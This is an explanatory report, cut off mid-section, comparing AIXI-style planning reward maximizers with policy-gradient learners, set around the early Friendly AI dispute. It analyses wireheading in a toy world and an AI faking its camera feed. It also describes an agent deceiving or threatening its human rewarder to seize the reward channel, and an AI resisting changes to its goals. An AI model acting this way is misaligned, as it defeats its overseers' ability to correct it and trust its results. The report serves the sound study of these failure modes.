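# Planning Reward Maximizers and Policy-Gradient Learners: Two Ways of Having a Goal, and the Early Dispute over Friendly AI

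## The Friendly AI dispute and the terms needed to follow it

In reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence system learns to act using reward, a number that scores its actions after it takes them. Reward can affect behaviour in at least two ways. Some agents predict how much reward each possible plan would bring and carry out the best one. In other systems, reward only adjusts the internal settings that produce behaviour, and the system doesn't have to predict reward or try to get it. The difference matters to an old argument about whether advanced AI will be dangerous unless its designers take special care, because people on both sides wrote about "reinforcement", "values" and "goals" without always making clear which kind of system they meant.

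For example, on 29 May 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote to Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, on SL4, an email list about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky did not want to pass regulations, but said that if he did, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, "which is, of course, invariably fatal". The next morning Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted the remark and replied, "Prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence."

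So one man thought the design was certain to kill, and the other thought intelligence was impossible without it. Both could be right only if every intelligent machine were deadly, which neither believed, so they may have been talking about different machines.

### The parties

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but soon began to worry about the dangers of AI. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, mostly on software for visualizing scientific data.

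Hibbard (2003) opened their thread on 9 May 2003 with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, in which he complained that the institute ignored politics, left its key terms undefined and had an inadequate theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky (2003) replied on 10 May, listing six assumptions behind Hibbard's political advice and rejecting all six "due to a different model of AI". Hibbard (2003) agreed on 11 May that they had different models. Yet the six assumptions concern matters such as how gradually AI will develop and whether officials can judge a design by looking at it, and none concerns what reward does inside the machine. On learning itself, each stated his position in one line. Yudkowsky held that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities on evidence), while Hibbard held that learning came first and that reasoning evolved to serve it.

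Others joined the dispute over the next nine years. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, had written a glowing blurb for Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length statement of the institute's position, but he later became one of that position's better-known critics. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he reported finding no clear logical argument for it anywhere in the institute's writings. Daniel Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser wrote papers on the institute's side in 2011 and 2012. On Usenet, the old network of discussion groups, Curt Welch and Tim Tyler argued about Dewey's paper.

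### What the Friendly AI thesis claimed

"Friendly", with a capital F, is a technical term. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the institute released on 15 June 2001, used it for AI that can make "real-world plans in pursuit of goals" and that benefits people and does not harm them. This first definition therefore excludes a system that reacts to its surroundings without making plans, even if it was trained with reward.

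The thesis is that a self-improving AI will be dangerous unless its designers deliberately make its goals benevolent and keep them that way. The argument starts from the claim that an AI that can rewrite itself may pass the human level and keep improving, perhaps within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky defended assuming such speed partly as engineering caution. Someone estimating the revenue of a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic, but someone deciding how strong to build it should assume ten times the expected traffic, and a designer of Friendly AI is in the same position as the bridge's builder. But Yudkowsky was also making a forecast, since he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

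Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the danger comes from indifference, not malice. People need energy and materials to live, and an AI may use these for something else. A wide range of goals would lead to the same result, and an AI with such a goal might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to.

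The designers also cannot count on fixing a bad goal afterwards. *What is Friendly AI?*, an introductory article published on KurzweilAI.net on 3 May 2001, gives the example of a self-modifying AI whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. When red cars are wanted instead, the AI predicts that its future self will paint cars red if it lets the programmers change its goal. That future is worse by its current goal, so it resists the change. The article proposes making the AI treat its goals as uncertain beliefs about what its programmers intended, which they can correct, with a guess that this would take little effort compared with building the AI. An AI's tendency to preserve its goals can also work in humanity's favour. In the 2010 summary, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people now. A benevolent AI should preserve its benevolence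 for the same reason, so the institute wanted to build an AI that prefers to be Friendly rather than one that obeys unwillingly.

The painter has a goal, predicts possible futures, and compares them by that goal. The story does not involve reward, so it cannot show whether its conclusion also applies to a machine that learns from reward. That depends on what the learning produces inside the machine.

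Some of the critics agreed that there was a danger. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, and looked for ways to improve the odds. Hibbard thought unsafe AI was certain without political action, but he disagreed with the institute about where safety should come from.

### Hibbard's proposal of 2001

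Hibbard set out his plan in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a three-page column in *Computer Graphics* (volume 35, number 1) that condensed a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001). He began by rejecting laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and need judges, and he disliked the thought of a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Learning, by contrast, needs values to reinforce behaviour, and in people these values are emotions. Hibbard thought that if designers chose the values well, machines would learn to behave well.

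Under the plan, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then build this recognizer into a more powerful machine as its innate emotion, so that human happiness reinforces the machine's behaviour positively and unhappiness negatively. Hibbard added that such machines could learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and could use those predictions as emotional values.

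He saw some of the risks. He warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might be reinforced by the deaths of unhappy people, so its values should not be reduced to a single number. He wanted it to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He also wanted the machines to have no self-interested values.

Hibbard (2003) turned the proposal into a draft law in a message of 29 May 2003, after Yudkowsky had challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would help. The law would require any machine that learns, and that exceeds some threshold of computing power (he guessed 10^15 operations per second), to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Yudkowsky (2003) gave his "invariably fatal" verdict about an hour and a half later, arguing that drugs, or vast numbers of tiny mannequins, would satisfy the happiness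 test just as well as happy people.

Hibbard's 2001 column leaves unclear what kind of machine he had in mind. "Positively reinforced when we are happy" could describe a process that only strengthens whatever behaviour came before our happiness. But he also wrote that the machines should *want* us to be happy, and he gave them predictions of happiness, which sounds more like an agent that looks ahead and pursues a goal.

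### The vocabulary

Suppose a robot carries medicines around a hospital. Its *reward* might be 1 each time a nurse signs for a parcel. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over some period, so a shift with thirty signatures has a return of 30. Designers often make later rewards count for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

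With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3.

The robot's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. For example, part of a policy might be to go to the charger when the battery is below 20 per cent. In current systems the policy is often a neural network, whose parameters (adjustable numbers) determine the probability of each action in each situation.

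A *world model* is what the robot uses to predict the results of its actions, for instance that the east lift will take four minutes at noon. *Planning* means choosing an action by comparing such predictions. If the robot predicts that the lift would take four minutes and the ramp two, it takes the ramp. A diagram in Yudkowsky's 2001 book shows a similar choice. The predicted consequences of doing A have a total desirability of 23.75 and those of not doing A have a total of 8.94, so the mind does A.

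The robot could have a world model but never use it to choose actions, or have a policy and no world model. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) divides a typical reinforcement learning problem into a policy, a reward signal and a value function (an estimate of future return), and notes that only some writers add an internal model of the environment.

A *utility function* assigns a score to possible states of the world or possible futures. It is easy to confuse with reward, since both use numbers to rate how good things are. The hospital robot might score each afternoon it can foresee by how many patients get the right medicine. It computes that score from its own predictions, whereas it receives reward from outside. If the robot learned to forge signatures, its reward would go up but the utility of its afternoon would not. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm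 (2012) relied on this distinction when they defined an advanced AI's goal system as a utility function over states of affairs. They explicitly set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal they took to be maximizing expected reward.

*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. If the robot's battery dies at four o'clock and it misses ten deliveries, the mistake may have been skipping the charger at nine. Hibbard, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, called this the main difficulty in building a reinforcement learner, because the reward may come long after the behaviour, with many other behaviours in between. His answer was simulation. Someone thinking through a chess game can imagine a move and its result close together, and learn from that, even if the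 real result is an hour away. Hibbard therefore saw a world model as part of how any intelligent system learns from reward, and by "reinforcement learning" he usually meant learning from reward with the help of such a model.

### A toy world

This report later compares the agents using a small example in which an episode lasts ten steps and the agent chooses Work or Reach on each step. Work earns a reward of 1. A single Reach earns nothing and changes nothing. Two in a row also earn nothing, but they give the agent control of the reward button, which is worth 5 on every later step. The designers put the button there to encourage work. *Wireheading* means taking over the source of the reward instead of doing what the reward was for.

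| What the agent does | Return, without discounting |
|---|---|
| Works on all ten steps | 10 |
| Works nine times and Reaches once | 9 |
| Reaches twice at the start | 0 + 0 + 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Works four times, then Reaches twice | 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 × 5 = 24 |
| Works seven times, then Reaches twice | 7 + 0 + 0 + 5 = 12 |
| Works eight times, then Reaches twice | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 |

An agent that works for k steps and then takes the button gets 40 − 4k. Taking the button beats honest work as long as at least one step remains afterwards to collect the reward. With discounting, reaching for the button immediately still has the higher return unless the discount factor γ is below about 0.45, which would make a reward two steps away worth about a fifth of one now.

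To get the best return in the table, an agent must first lose a point, since the first Reach brings nothing by itself. The ranking also depends on what the utility function counts. One that counted steps of actual work would rank working throughout first, with 10, because taking the button means giving up at least two of those steps.

A return of forty is higher than a return of ten, but what an agent does depends on whether it represents the return and compares plans by it, or has only a policy that past rewards have shaped. This raises the question of what kind of goal each agent has, and whether the second has one at all.

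The other question is historical, and concerns which kind of agent each author meant. In the published abstract of *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey writes that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards. In the Usenet thread of the same name, which opens with Tyler (2011), Welch replied that Dewey's proposed alternatives would be reward maximizers too once somebody built them. Dewey's formulas build on the idealized planner AIXI and require an agent to choose its moves by simulating the future. Welch said that no practical AI would do this, while Tyler expected machine intelligence to do more or less that.

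## Agents that predict reward and plan to obtain it

A *planning reward maximizer* predicts how much reward it would receive under different plans and follows the plan with the highest expected total. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, but its definition is exact enough that researchers can often work out what it would do, and they still use it to describe the limit of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, describes machines as moving along a continuum that ends in Universal AI, the theory that grew up around AIXI.

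### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At step k the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment sends back an input xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. AIXI chooses its action like this:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{xₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{xₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

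ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_{q : q(a₁…aₘ) = x₁…xₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI's world model is ξ. Each q is a computer program that takes the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards, so it serves as a hypothesis about how the world works. ξ is the sum of the weights of all programs that print the whole sequence of inputs. Each program's weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. A program that gets any past input wrong drops out of the sum, and AIXI needs no other learning procedure.

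Suppose AIXI is in the toy world and has only chosen Work. One program gives a reward of 1 for each Work. A longer program does the same, but after two Reaches in a row it also gives AIXI a button that yields a reward of 5 per step. Both programs fit the history so far, so both stay in the sum. If the longer program is three bits longer, it gets an eighth of the shorter one's weight.

The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) adds up the rewards from now until step m. The sum matters in games like chess, where the reward comes only at the end. Hutter points out that an agent that maximized only its next reward would play chess very badly.

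The alternating max and Σ signs are in between. The max means that AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at each future step. It does not choose what the environment sends back, so the Σ averages over the possible inputs, weighted by ξ. The signs have to alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. For example, someone who walks to a bus stop can take a taxi if the bus doesn't come, and the value of walking there should include that option.

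The last term is the horizon m, the step at which AIXI stops counting reward. Hutter calls this the only significant arbitrariness in the model. A short horizon makes the agent shortsighted, but an infinite one can be worse. In Hutter's example, an agent gets reward only on holiday, and can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then take 100 off. If it lives forever, it always gains by working a little longer first, so it never takes a holiday or gets any reward.

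### Running an approximation

AIXI is uncomputable because ξ ranges over all programs, and some of them run forever without printing their next output. No algorithm can tell in general which ones those are. A computer could get closer to AIXI's choice by running longer, but it could never verify that it had finished. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that considers only programs up to length l and lets each run for time t. Its computing time per step grows as t · 2^l, and for programs of just 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

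*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both halves of the equation to build an agent that could run. Context tree weighting, which predicts the next input by averaging over many small models of how it depends on recent history, replaced the sum over all programs. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, replaced the search through all futures. The agent did well in several environments with random events and hidden information. It could play Pac-Man, according to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*.

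The world model limits planning agents even in tiny worlds. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested related agents in mazes of square tiles. An agent loses 1 point for each step onto an empty tile, loses 10 for walking into a wall, and sometimes gains 100 on a tile that dispenses reward. A 6 × 6 maze with only two kinds of tile has 2^36 possible layouts, about 70 billion, which was too many to list. So they gave one agent the layout and left it uncertain only about where the dispenser was, and they gave another a model that treats each tile separately. Planning reward maximizers therefore exist, but their world models are far weaker than AIXI's.

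### The planner and the button

Before its first step, a planning reward maximizer with an accurate model of the ten-step toy world compares the reward of 10 it would get by working throughout with the 40 it would get by going straight for the button. It chooses to reach for the button from this prediction alone, although it has never touched the button and no reward has ever followed a Reach.

The planner also doesn't have to unlearn a habit of working. Aslanides and colleagues note that a planner like theirs has to calculate its policy from scratch at each step, whereas a model-free agent stores its policy, for example in a neural network. If a planner finds out about the button only after four steps of Work, it compares 24 with 10 and reaches for the button on the fifth step.

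All this assumes that the agent's model is accurate. Suppose instead that the agent gives probability p to the button working. If it reaches twice, it gets 40 if the button works; otherwise, it goes back to Work and gets 8. The expected return is 40p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 32p, which exceeds 10 when p is above 1/16. In the example with two programs, the agent reaches if the button program is three bits longer than its rival (p = 1/9) and keeps working if it is four bits longer (p = 1/17).

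The agent needs less confidence to try the button when more steps remain. For an episode of n steps, the threshold is 1/(2(n − 2)), or about one in 2,000 when n is 1,000. An agent with a long future would therefore try the button on a slight suspicion, provided a failed attempt wastes no more than two steps of work.

An agent that starts below the threshold may never find out that it is wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. It may choose Work ten thousand times and learn nothing about Reach. The starting weights matter too, and they depend on the programs' lengths, which depend on the choice of programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case called the dogmatic prior,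 under which the agent is nearly certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some particular policy. If that policy is "always Work", AIXI will leave the button alone because of this prior, whatever reward pressing the button would actually bring.

The agent also has to plan far enough ahead, which in the toy world means three steps. If it looks only two steps ahead, it predicts a total reward of 0 for reaching and 2 for working, so it works. With a third step, the totals become 5 and 3, so it reaches.

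Finally, the calculation treats the reward signal as the reward itself. In Hutter's equation, rₖ is a number that arrives as part of the input. Nothing in the equation represents what the designers meant to encourage, so a reward of 5 counts the same whether it comes from the designers or from the agent itself.

### Planners with a fixed utility function

A *fixed-utility planner* searches through possible futures in the same way but scores them differently. Its equation is the AIXI equation with (rₖ + … + rₘ) replaced by U(a₁x₁…aₘxₘ), a utility function that scores each complete history of actions and inputs. Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, worked this out in a 2012 post, *Universal agents and utility functions*. If U adds up the rewards in the history, the result is AIXI again, so the two kinds of planner differ only in what U depends on. Heinisch thought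 that specifying U was strictly harder than supplying rewards, but also strictly safer, because the designers have to know U in advance.

Suppose a fixed-utility planner has a utility function U that counts the steps on which it chooses Work, so working at every step scores highest. This planner chooses Work, while a reward maximizer with the same model of the world chooses Reach. The fixed-utility planner can predict exactly which actions would yield 40 units of reward, but this doesn't affect its choice because U doesn't count reward.

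That was easy because the agent's actions are part of the history, so U can count them directly. Usually people care about results in the world, and the agent's evidence of those results comes from its sensors. Suppose the designers want finished boxes, and U adds up the number of boxes that a camera shows on each step. Working puts one box in view. Two Reaches in a row now give the agent control of the camera feed, and it can then make the feed show five boxes on every step, whether or not there are any. Working throughout scores 10, and taking over the feed scores 40. The planner therefore fakes the result, even though its utility function is fixed and it ignores the reward signal.

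Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected to Heinisch's proposal because a utility function on histories can penalize actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties. Mennen suggested applying the utility function U to a program q and a sequence of actions instead. The program represents the whole world, including the parts that the agent can't see, so U can depend on the number of actual boxes rather than on what the camera shows. The agent then predicts that taking over the feed will produce pictures of boxes but no actual boxes, and gives that plan a low score without having to try it.

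Mennen concluded that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading. That seems right if U can identify a box in any program that might describe the world, but this is difficult because the programs have no standard format and nothing in them is labelled "box". A commenter on Heinisch's post raised the related question of how a machine can tell real utility from apparent utility when it has only sensory data. Mennen's proposal partly answers this, because the agent judges a plan by what it predicts will happen, not by what it will see afterwards. But the agent still needs sensory data to infer which program describes its world, and a mistake there could also mislead it about the boxes.

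The word "fixed" matters when a plan could change the utility function. Heinisch considered a planner that maximizes whatever utility function it will have at the end. Such a planner would accept a new function that rates every future as perfect. A commenter proposed a planner that scores futures by its current function, while predicting that its later self will act on the new one. In the commenter's example, the agent chooses A or B twice, and it currently values AA at 10, BB at 1, BA at 0 and AB at −1. It predicts that something will alter its function before the second choice and make it pick B. It therefore starts with B, because BB is worth 1 and AB is worth −1. The car-painting AI in the Singularity Institute's 2001 article reasons this way when it resists a new goal.

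Goertzel had drawn a similar distinction in 2009, which Tyler (2009) quotes in *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*. Goertzel wrote that reward-seeking means planning for "a future that, in the future, you will consider to be good". A fixed-utility planner instead tries to bring about a future that it considers good now. Tyler agreed that reinforcement learning systems would wirehead if defined in Goertzel's way, but stressed that this conclusion depends on the definition.

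### Would AIXI seize its reward channel?

Many people have argued that AIXI would take control of its own reward, and Dewey's 2011 paper is one example. The argument has these premises:

1. AIXI takes the plan with the highest expected sum of reward inputs.
2. Some course of action open to it would give it control of those inputs.
3. Its world model gives enough weight to programs that predict this.
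4. Controlling the inputs would bring more reward before the horizon than doing the task, after allowing for costs and risks.

AIXI therefore seizes the reward channel. Concluding that this would be dangerous for people requires two more premises, that they might take the channel back and that AIXI could make this less likely by deceiving or disabling them.

The premise about maximizing is true by definition. Whether AIXI can get control of its reward depends on how people have connected it to the world, and Heinisch's example suggests that such control would be hard to rule out. If a man called Bob rewards AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI can deceive him, threaten him, or get someone else to replace him. If a computer calculates the reward, AIXI may find a way to reprogram the computer. AIXI's world model might never include a route to reward that AIXI hasn't tried, as with the button, but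 AIXI might also infer the route from other evidence, such as watching Bob.

In a 2011 paper, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau simplified the question by giving the agent a "delusion box", a device that changes its inputs before it receives them. They showed that reinforcement learning agents will choose to use it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considered this a precise analogy to the experiment that gave wireheading its name, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. But the box gives the agent control over its inputs from the start, so the result mainly shows what such agents would choose and provides little evidence about how easily they could gain that control outside a thought experiment.

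In 2003, Hutter conceded that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, but regarded this as a problem with any intelligence above the human level, not with AIXI in particular. Hutter was more optimistic about settings with no people to manipulate, such as those where the reward depends on the agent's survival. AIXI might then hack its reward directly, but this is unlikely to help it survive for long, so it would probably resist, "just as most humans don't take hard drugs".

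According to this reply, AIXI wants only reward but would not get more of it by seizing the reward channel. This can be correct. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step gives a reward of 1 for honest work or 5 for being at the button. An agent at the button neglects its upkeep and breaks down after s steps. Honest work yields 1,000 in total and the button yields 5s, so the agent should leave the button alone if it expects to last fewer than 200 steps there. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with the same structure. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending everything each time. If rewards lose half their value at each step, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3.

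But if the agent can hold the button and also maintain itself, a long horizon gives it a reason to do both, and to stop anyone from interfering. Drugs harm people by damaging the body, but a high number on an input channel doesn't have to damage anything, and a more capable agent should be better at avoiding any side effects. So Hutter's reply seems strongest for weak agents, rather than the capable ones people were worried about.

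The comparison with drugs has another weakness. According to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, Hibbard argues that most of us avoid drugs because addiction would change our motives in ways that are bad by our current preferences. A fixed-utility planner reasons this way, but AIXI only forecasts reward and has no current preferences about its motives, so this explanation gives it no reason to abstain. Some people do take hard drugs, which is why Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, uses addicts as an example of agents that have wireheaded themselves.

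AIXI may also be bad at foreseeing harm to itself. The dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI's hypotheses cannot represent its future behaviour as depending on a physical object that can break, so it could expect its memory to survive any damage to its body. One character suggests training it, for example by lowering its reward a little as it starts to lift an anvil over its head. This might work for dangers that come on gradually, but Hutter had already noticed that many do not. A robot can work perfectly until its battery is almost flat and then stop for good, with no time to learn from the mistake. Hutter concluded that such robots need a built-in ability to survive. AIXI's forecast of its long-term reward could therefore leave out the harms that Hutter expected to deter it.

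Hutter seems to have become less optimistic. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which The New Atlantis covered, he still treated whether an advanced intelligence will like drugs as a question for theory to settle. But Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, say that AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" prevents people from using AIXI to solve arbitrary tasks. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever kind of reward they gave it.

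### Wider utility functions for AIXI

This worry is one reason Wyeth and Hutter give for rebuilding the theory without a special role for reward. Their agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function on whole histories, finite or infinite, and the environment doesn't have to send rewards. Heinisch and others had proposed similar agents, but Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to define the general class rigorously and show when an optimal policy exists.

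They require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t. The agent should claim it eventually, but whichever step it picks, the next one would be better.

Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to treat programs that stop producing output. Because of these programs, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. If the missing probability is read as the chance that the agent dies, the utility function must also score histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that reading, and suggest that the missing probability could represent ignorance instead. The agent would then consider every way of assigning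 it and plan for the worst. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two readings give the same values, because the worst that can follow is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. In other cases the values can differ. Planning for the worst has the technical advantage that if a computer can approximate the utility function from below, it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is not true in general if the missing probability is read as the chance of death.

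So an agent can learn and plan as AIXI does without having reward as its goal. But these utility functions are still defined over histories of actions and inputs, so Mennen's objection still applies. A planner whose utility is the number of boxes on its camera feed would prefer a fake feed showing five boxes to a real feed showing one.

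## Learners whose reward only changes their parameters

A planner predicts reward and then acts to get it. A *policy-gradient learner* can end up behaving the same way without predicting reward. During training, it makes actions more or less probable in proportion to the return that followed them, and the reward needs no other role. Williams (1992) introduced the basic method, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, and the methods that now train language models by reinforcement build on it.

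### Deriving the rule

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, and let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. An episode τ is a sequence of situations and actions, and it has a return G(τ). The expected return is the average over all possible episodes, weighted by their probabilities:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ) · G(τ)

Training should change θ so that J goes up. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J rises as each parameter increases. Changing θ alters how probable each episode is but not the return that the episode brings, so

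∇J = Σ_τ ∇P(τ) · G(τ)

There are far too many episodes to add up. But if each term were weighted by P(τ), the sum would be an average, and the learner could estimate it by running some episodes. A fact from calculus supplies the weight. The gradient of log P is ∇P divided by P, so ∇P = P · ∇log P, and therefore

∇J = Σ_τ P(τ) · G(τ) · ∇log P(τ)

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out. Only the policy's own terms remain, which gives the update

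θ ← θ + α · G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where α is a small step size. The learner runs an episode, notes the return, and moves its parameters in the direction that makes the actions it just took more probable. The higher the return, the further it moves them.

A policy-gradient learner doesn't need to know how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities drop out of the formula for its update. Williams suggested "non-model-based" as an informative name for such algorithms, and proved that their average update points in a direction that increases expected reward.

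Williams's rule also subtracts a baseline b, typically a running average of past returns, from the return G, so the multiplier becomes G − b. Actions then become more probable after a better-than-usual episode and less probable after a worse one. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it usually makes learning faster.

In 2000, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a more general result in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, which allows a learned estimate of the return to replace the actual return. Their example of a policy is a neural network whose input is a description of the situation. The return multiplies a change to the network's parameters and need not be an input to the network, though a designer could add past rewards as inputs.

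### One update with numbers

Suppose a policy has one parameter for each of two actions, θ_A and θ_B, both starting at 0. A softmax turns them into probabilities:

π(A) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

Both actions start at 50 per cent. The learner happens to take A and gets a reward of 1. For a softmax, the gradient of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 with respect to θ_A and −π(B) = −0.5 with respect to θ_B. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, θ_A rises to 0.05 and θ_B falls to −0.05. The new probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5 per cent.

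A reward of 5 would have raised it to about 62 per cent, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50. If the learner had taken B and received 1, B's probability would have risen to 52.5 per cent instead. The update is the same whether or not the action caused the reward. The rule relies on many repetitions, over which actions that cause more reward gain more probability than they lose.

### The learner and the button

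In the ten-step toy world, Work earns 1, and two Reaches in a row give control of a button worth 5 per step. Suppose a policy-gradient learner in this world has a very simple policy that chooses Reach with probability 0.001 on every step.

Two Reaches in a row can start at any of nine steps, each with a probability of one in a million, so they turn up in about 9 episodes per million. A single Reach turns up in about 9,900 episodes per million, and each time it costs a point. If p is the probability of Reach, the expected return for small p is roughly

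10 − 10p + 144p²

The second term is the work lost by reaching, and the third is the gain from the occasional pair. The expression falls as p rises from zero to about 3.5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the lost work outweighs the gain from pairs by about 70 to 1, so the average update makes Reach rarer. Once its probability has halved, two Reaches in a row occur in only about 2 episodes per million. The learner will most likely settle on honest work and a return of 10, whereas a planner with an accurate model would have pursued the return of 40 from the start.

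The rare episode can still happen. Suppose the learner reaches twice at the start, works for the remaining eight steps and collects 40, with a baseline of 10. If the step size is 0.01, this one episode raises the probability of Reach from 0.1 per cent to about 0.33 per cent. That is still below 3.5 per cent, so ordinary episodes tend to push it back down. If the step size is 0.1, the probability jumps to over 99 per cent, and the learner takes the button in nearly every episode from then on. Practical algorithms include safeguards against such jumps. For example, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, discourages updates that change the policy too much at once.

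The starting point also matters. If Reach began at 5 per cent, two in a row would occur in about 2 per cent of episodes, and the average update would favour the button from the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in this kind of training.

In each of these cases, the learner first pressed the button by chance, without predicting that it would give reward. The return then made the same actions more probable. So a learner like this can come to wirehead only by trying it.

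That conclusion holds exactly for a policy this simple. A neural network generalizes, so an update after one episode also changes what the network does in similar situations it has never encountered. A network that has learned to seize one kind of button might also seize another kind. Training might also produce a network that does some planning, which a later section discusses.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a general formula for what reward strengthens. For any trait an output can have, such as agreeing with the user, the change in the trait's average level after an update equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each output's probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a population. If none of the policy's possible outputs has the trait, the covariance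 is zero and training can't change the trait's average level.

A trait can also spread by accompanying reward without causing it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, following them accompanied reward, so the trained models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

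### What happens when the reward stops

If the designers freeze the parameters when training ends, reward can no longer affect the learner. A learner that has learned to work will keep working without reward, and one that has learned to take the reward button will still reach for it even after someone disconnects the button.

A planning reward maximizer uses expected reward to choose its actions. Once its model shows that the button gives no reward, it expects 8 from trying the button and 10 from working throughout, so it works. If it learns that there will be no reward at all, every plan scores 0 and it has no reason to prefer one to another.

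Reward can also be removed while learning continues, and the effect then depends on the algorithm. With no baseline, every change is multiplied by a return of 0, so the policy stays the same. With a baseline of 10, the first unrewarded episodes count as ten points worse than usual, and the learner's habits weaken until the baseline has also fallen to 0. Many language models train with a group-relative method, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the others'. As *Why2Speak* (2026) points out, there is no update if all the answers get the same reward. Removing reward altogether would therefore leave such a model's habits in place.

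### Learners that store predictions of reward

Policy gradient is a kind of *model-free learning*, which means learning from reward without building or consulting an explicit world model. Other model-free methods store predictions of reward, and people can easily mistake these predictions for planning.

Q-learning keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation and action, which estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

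Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

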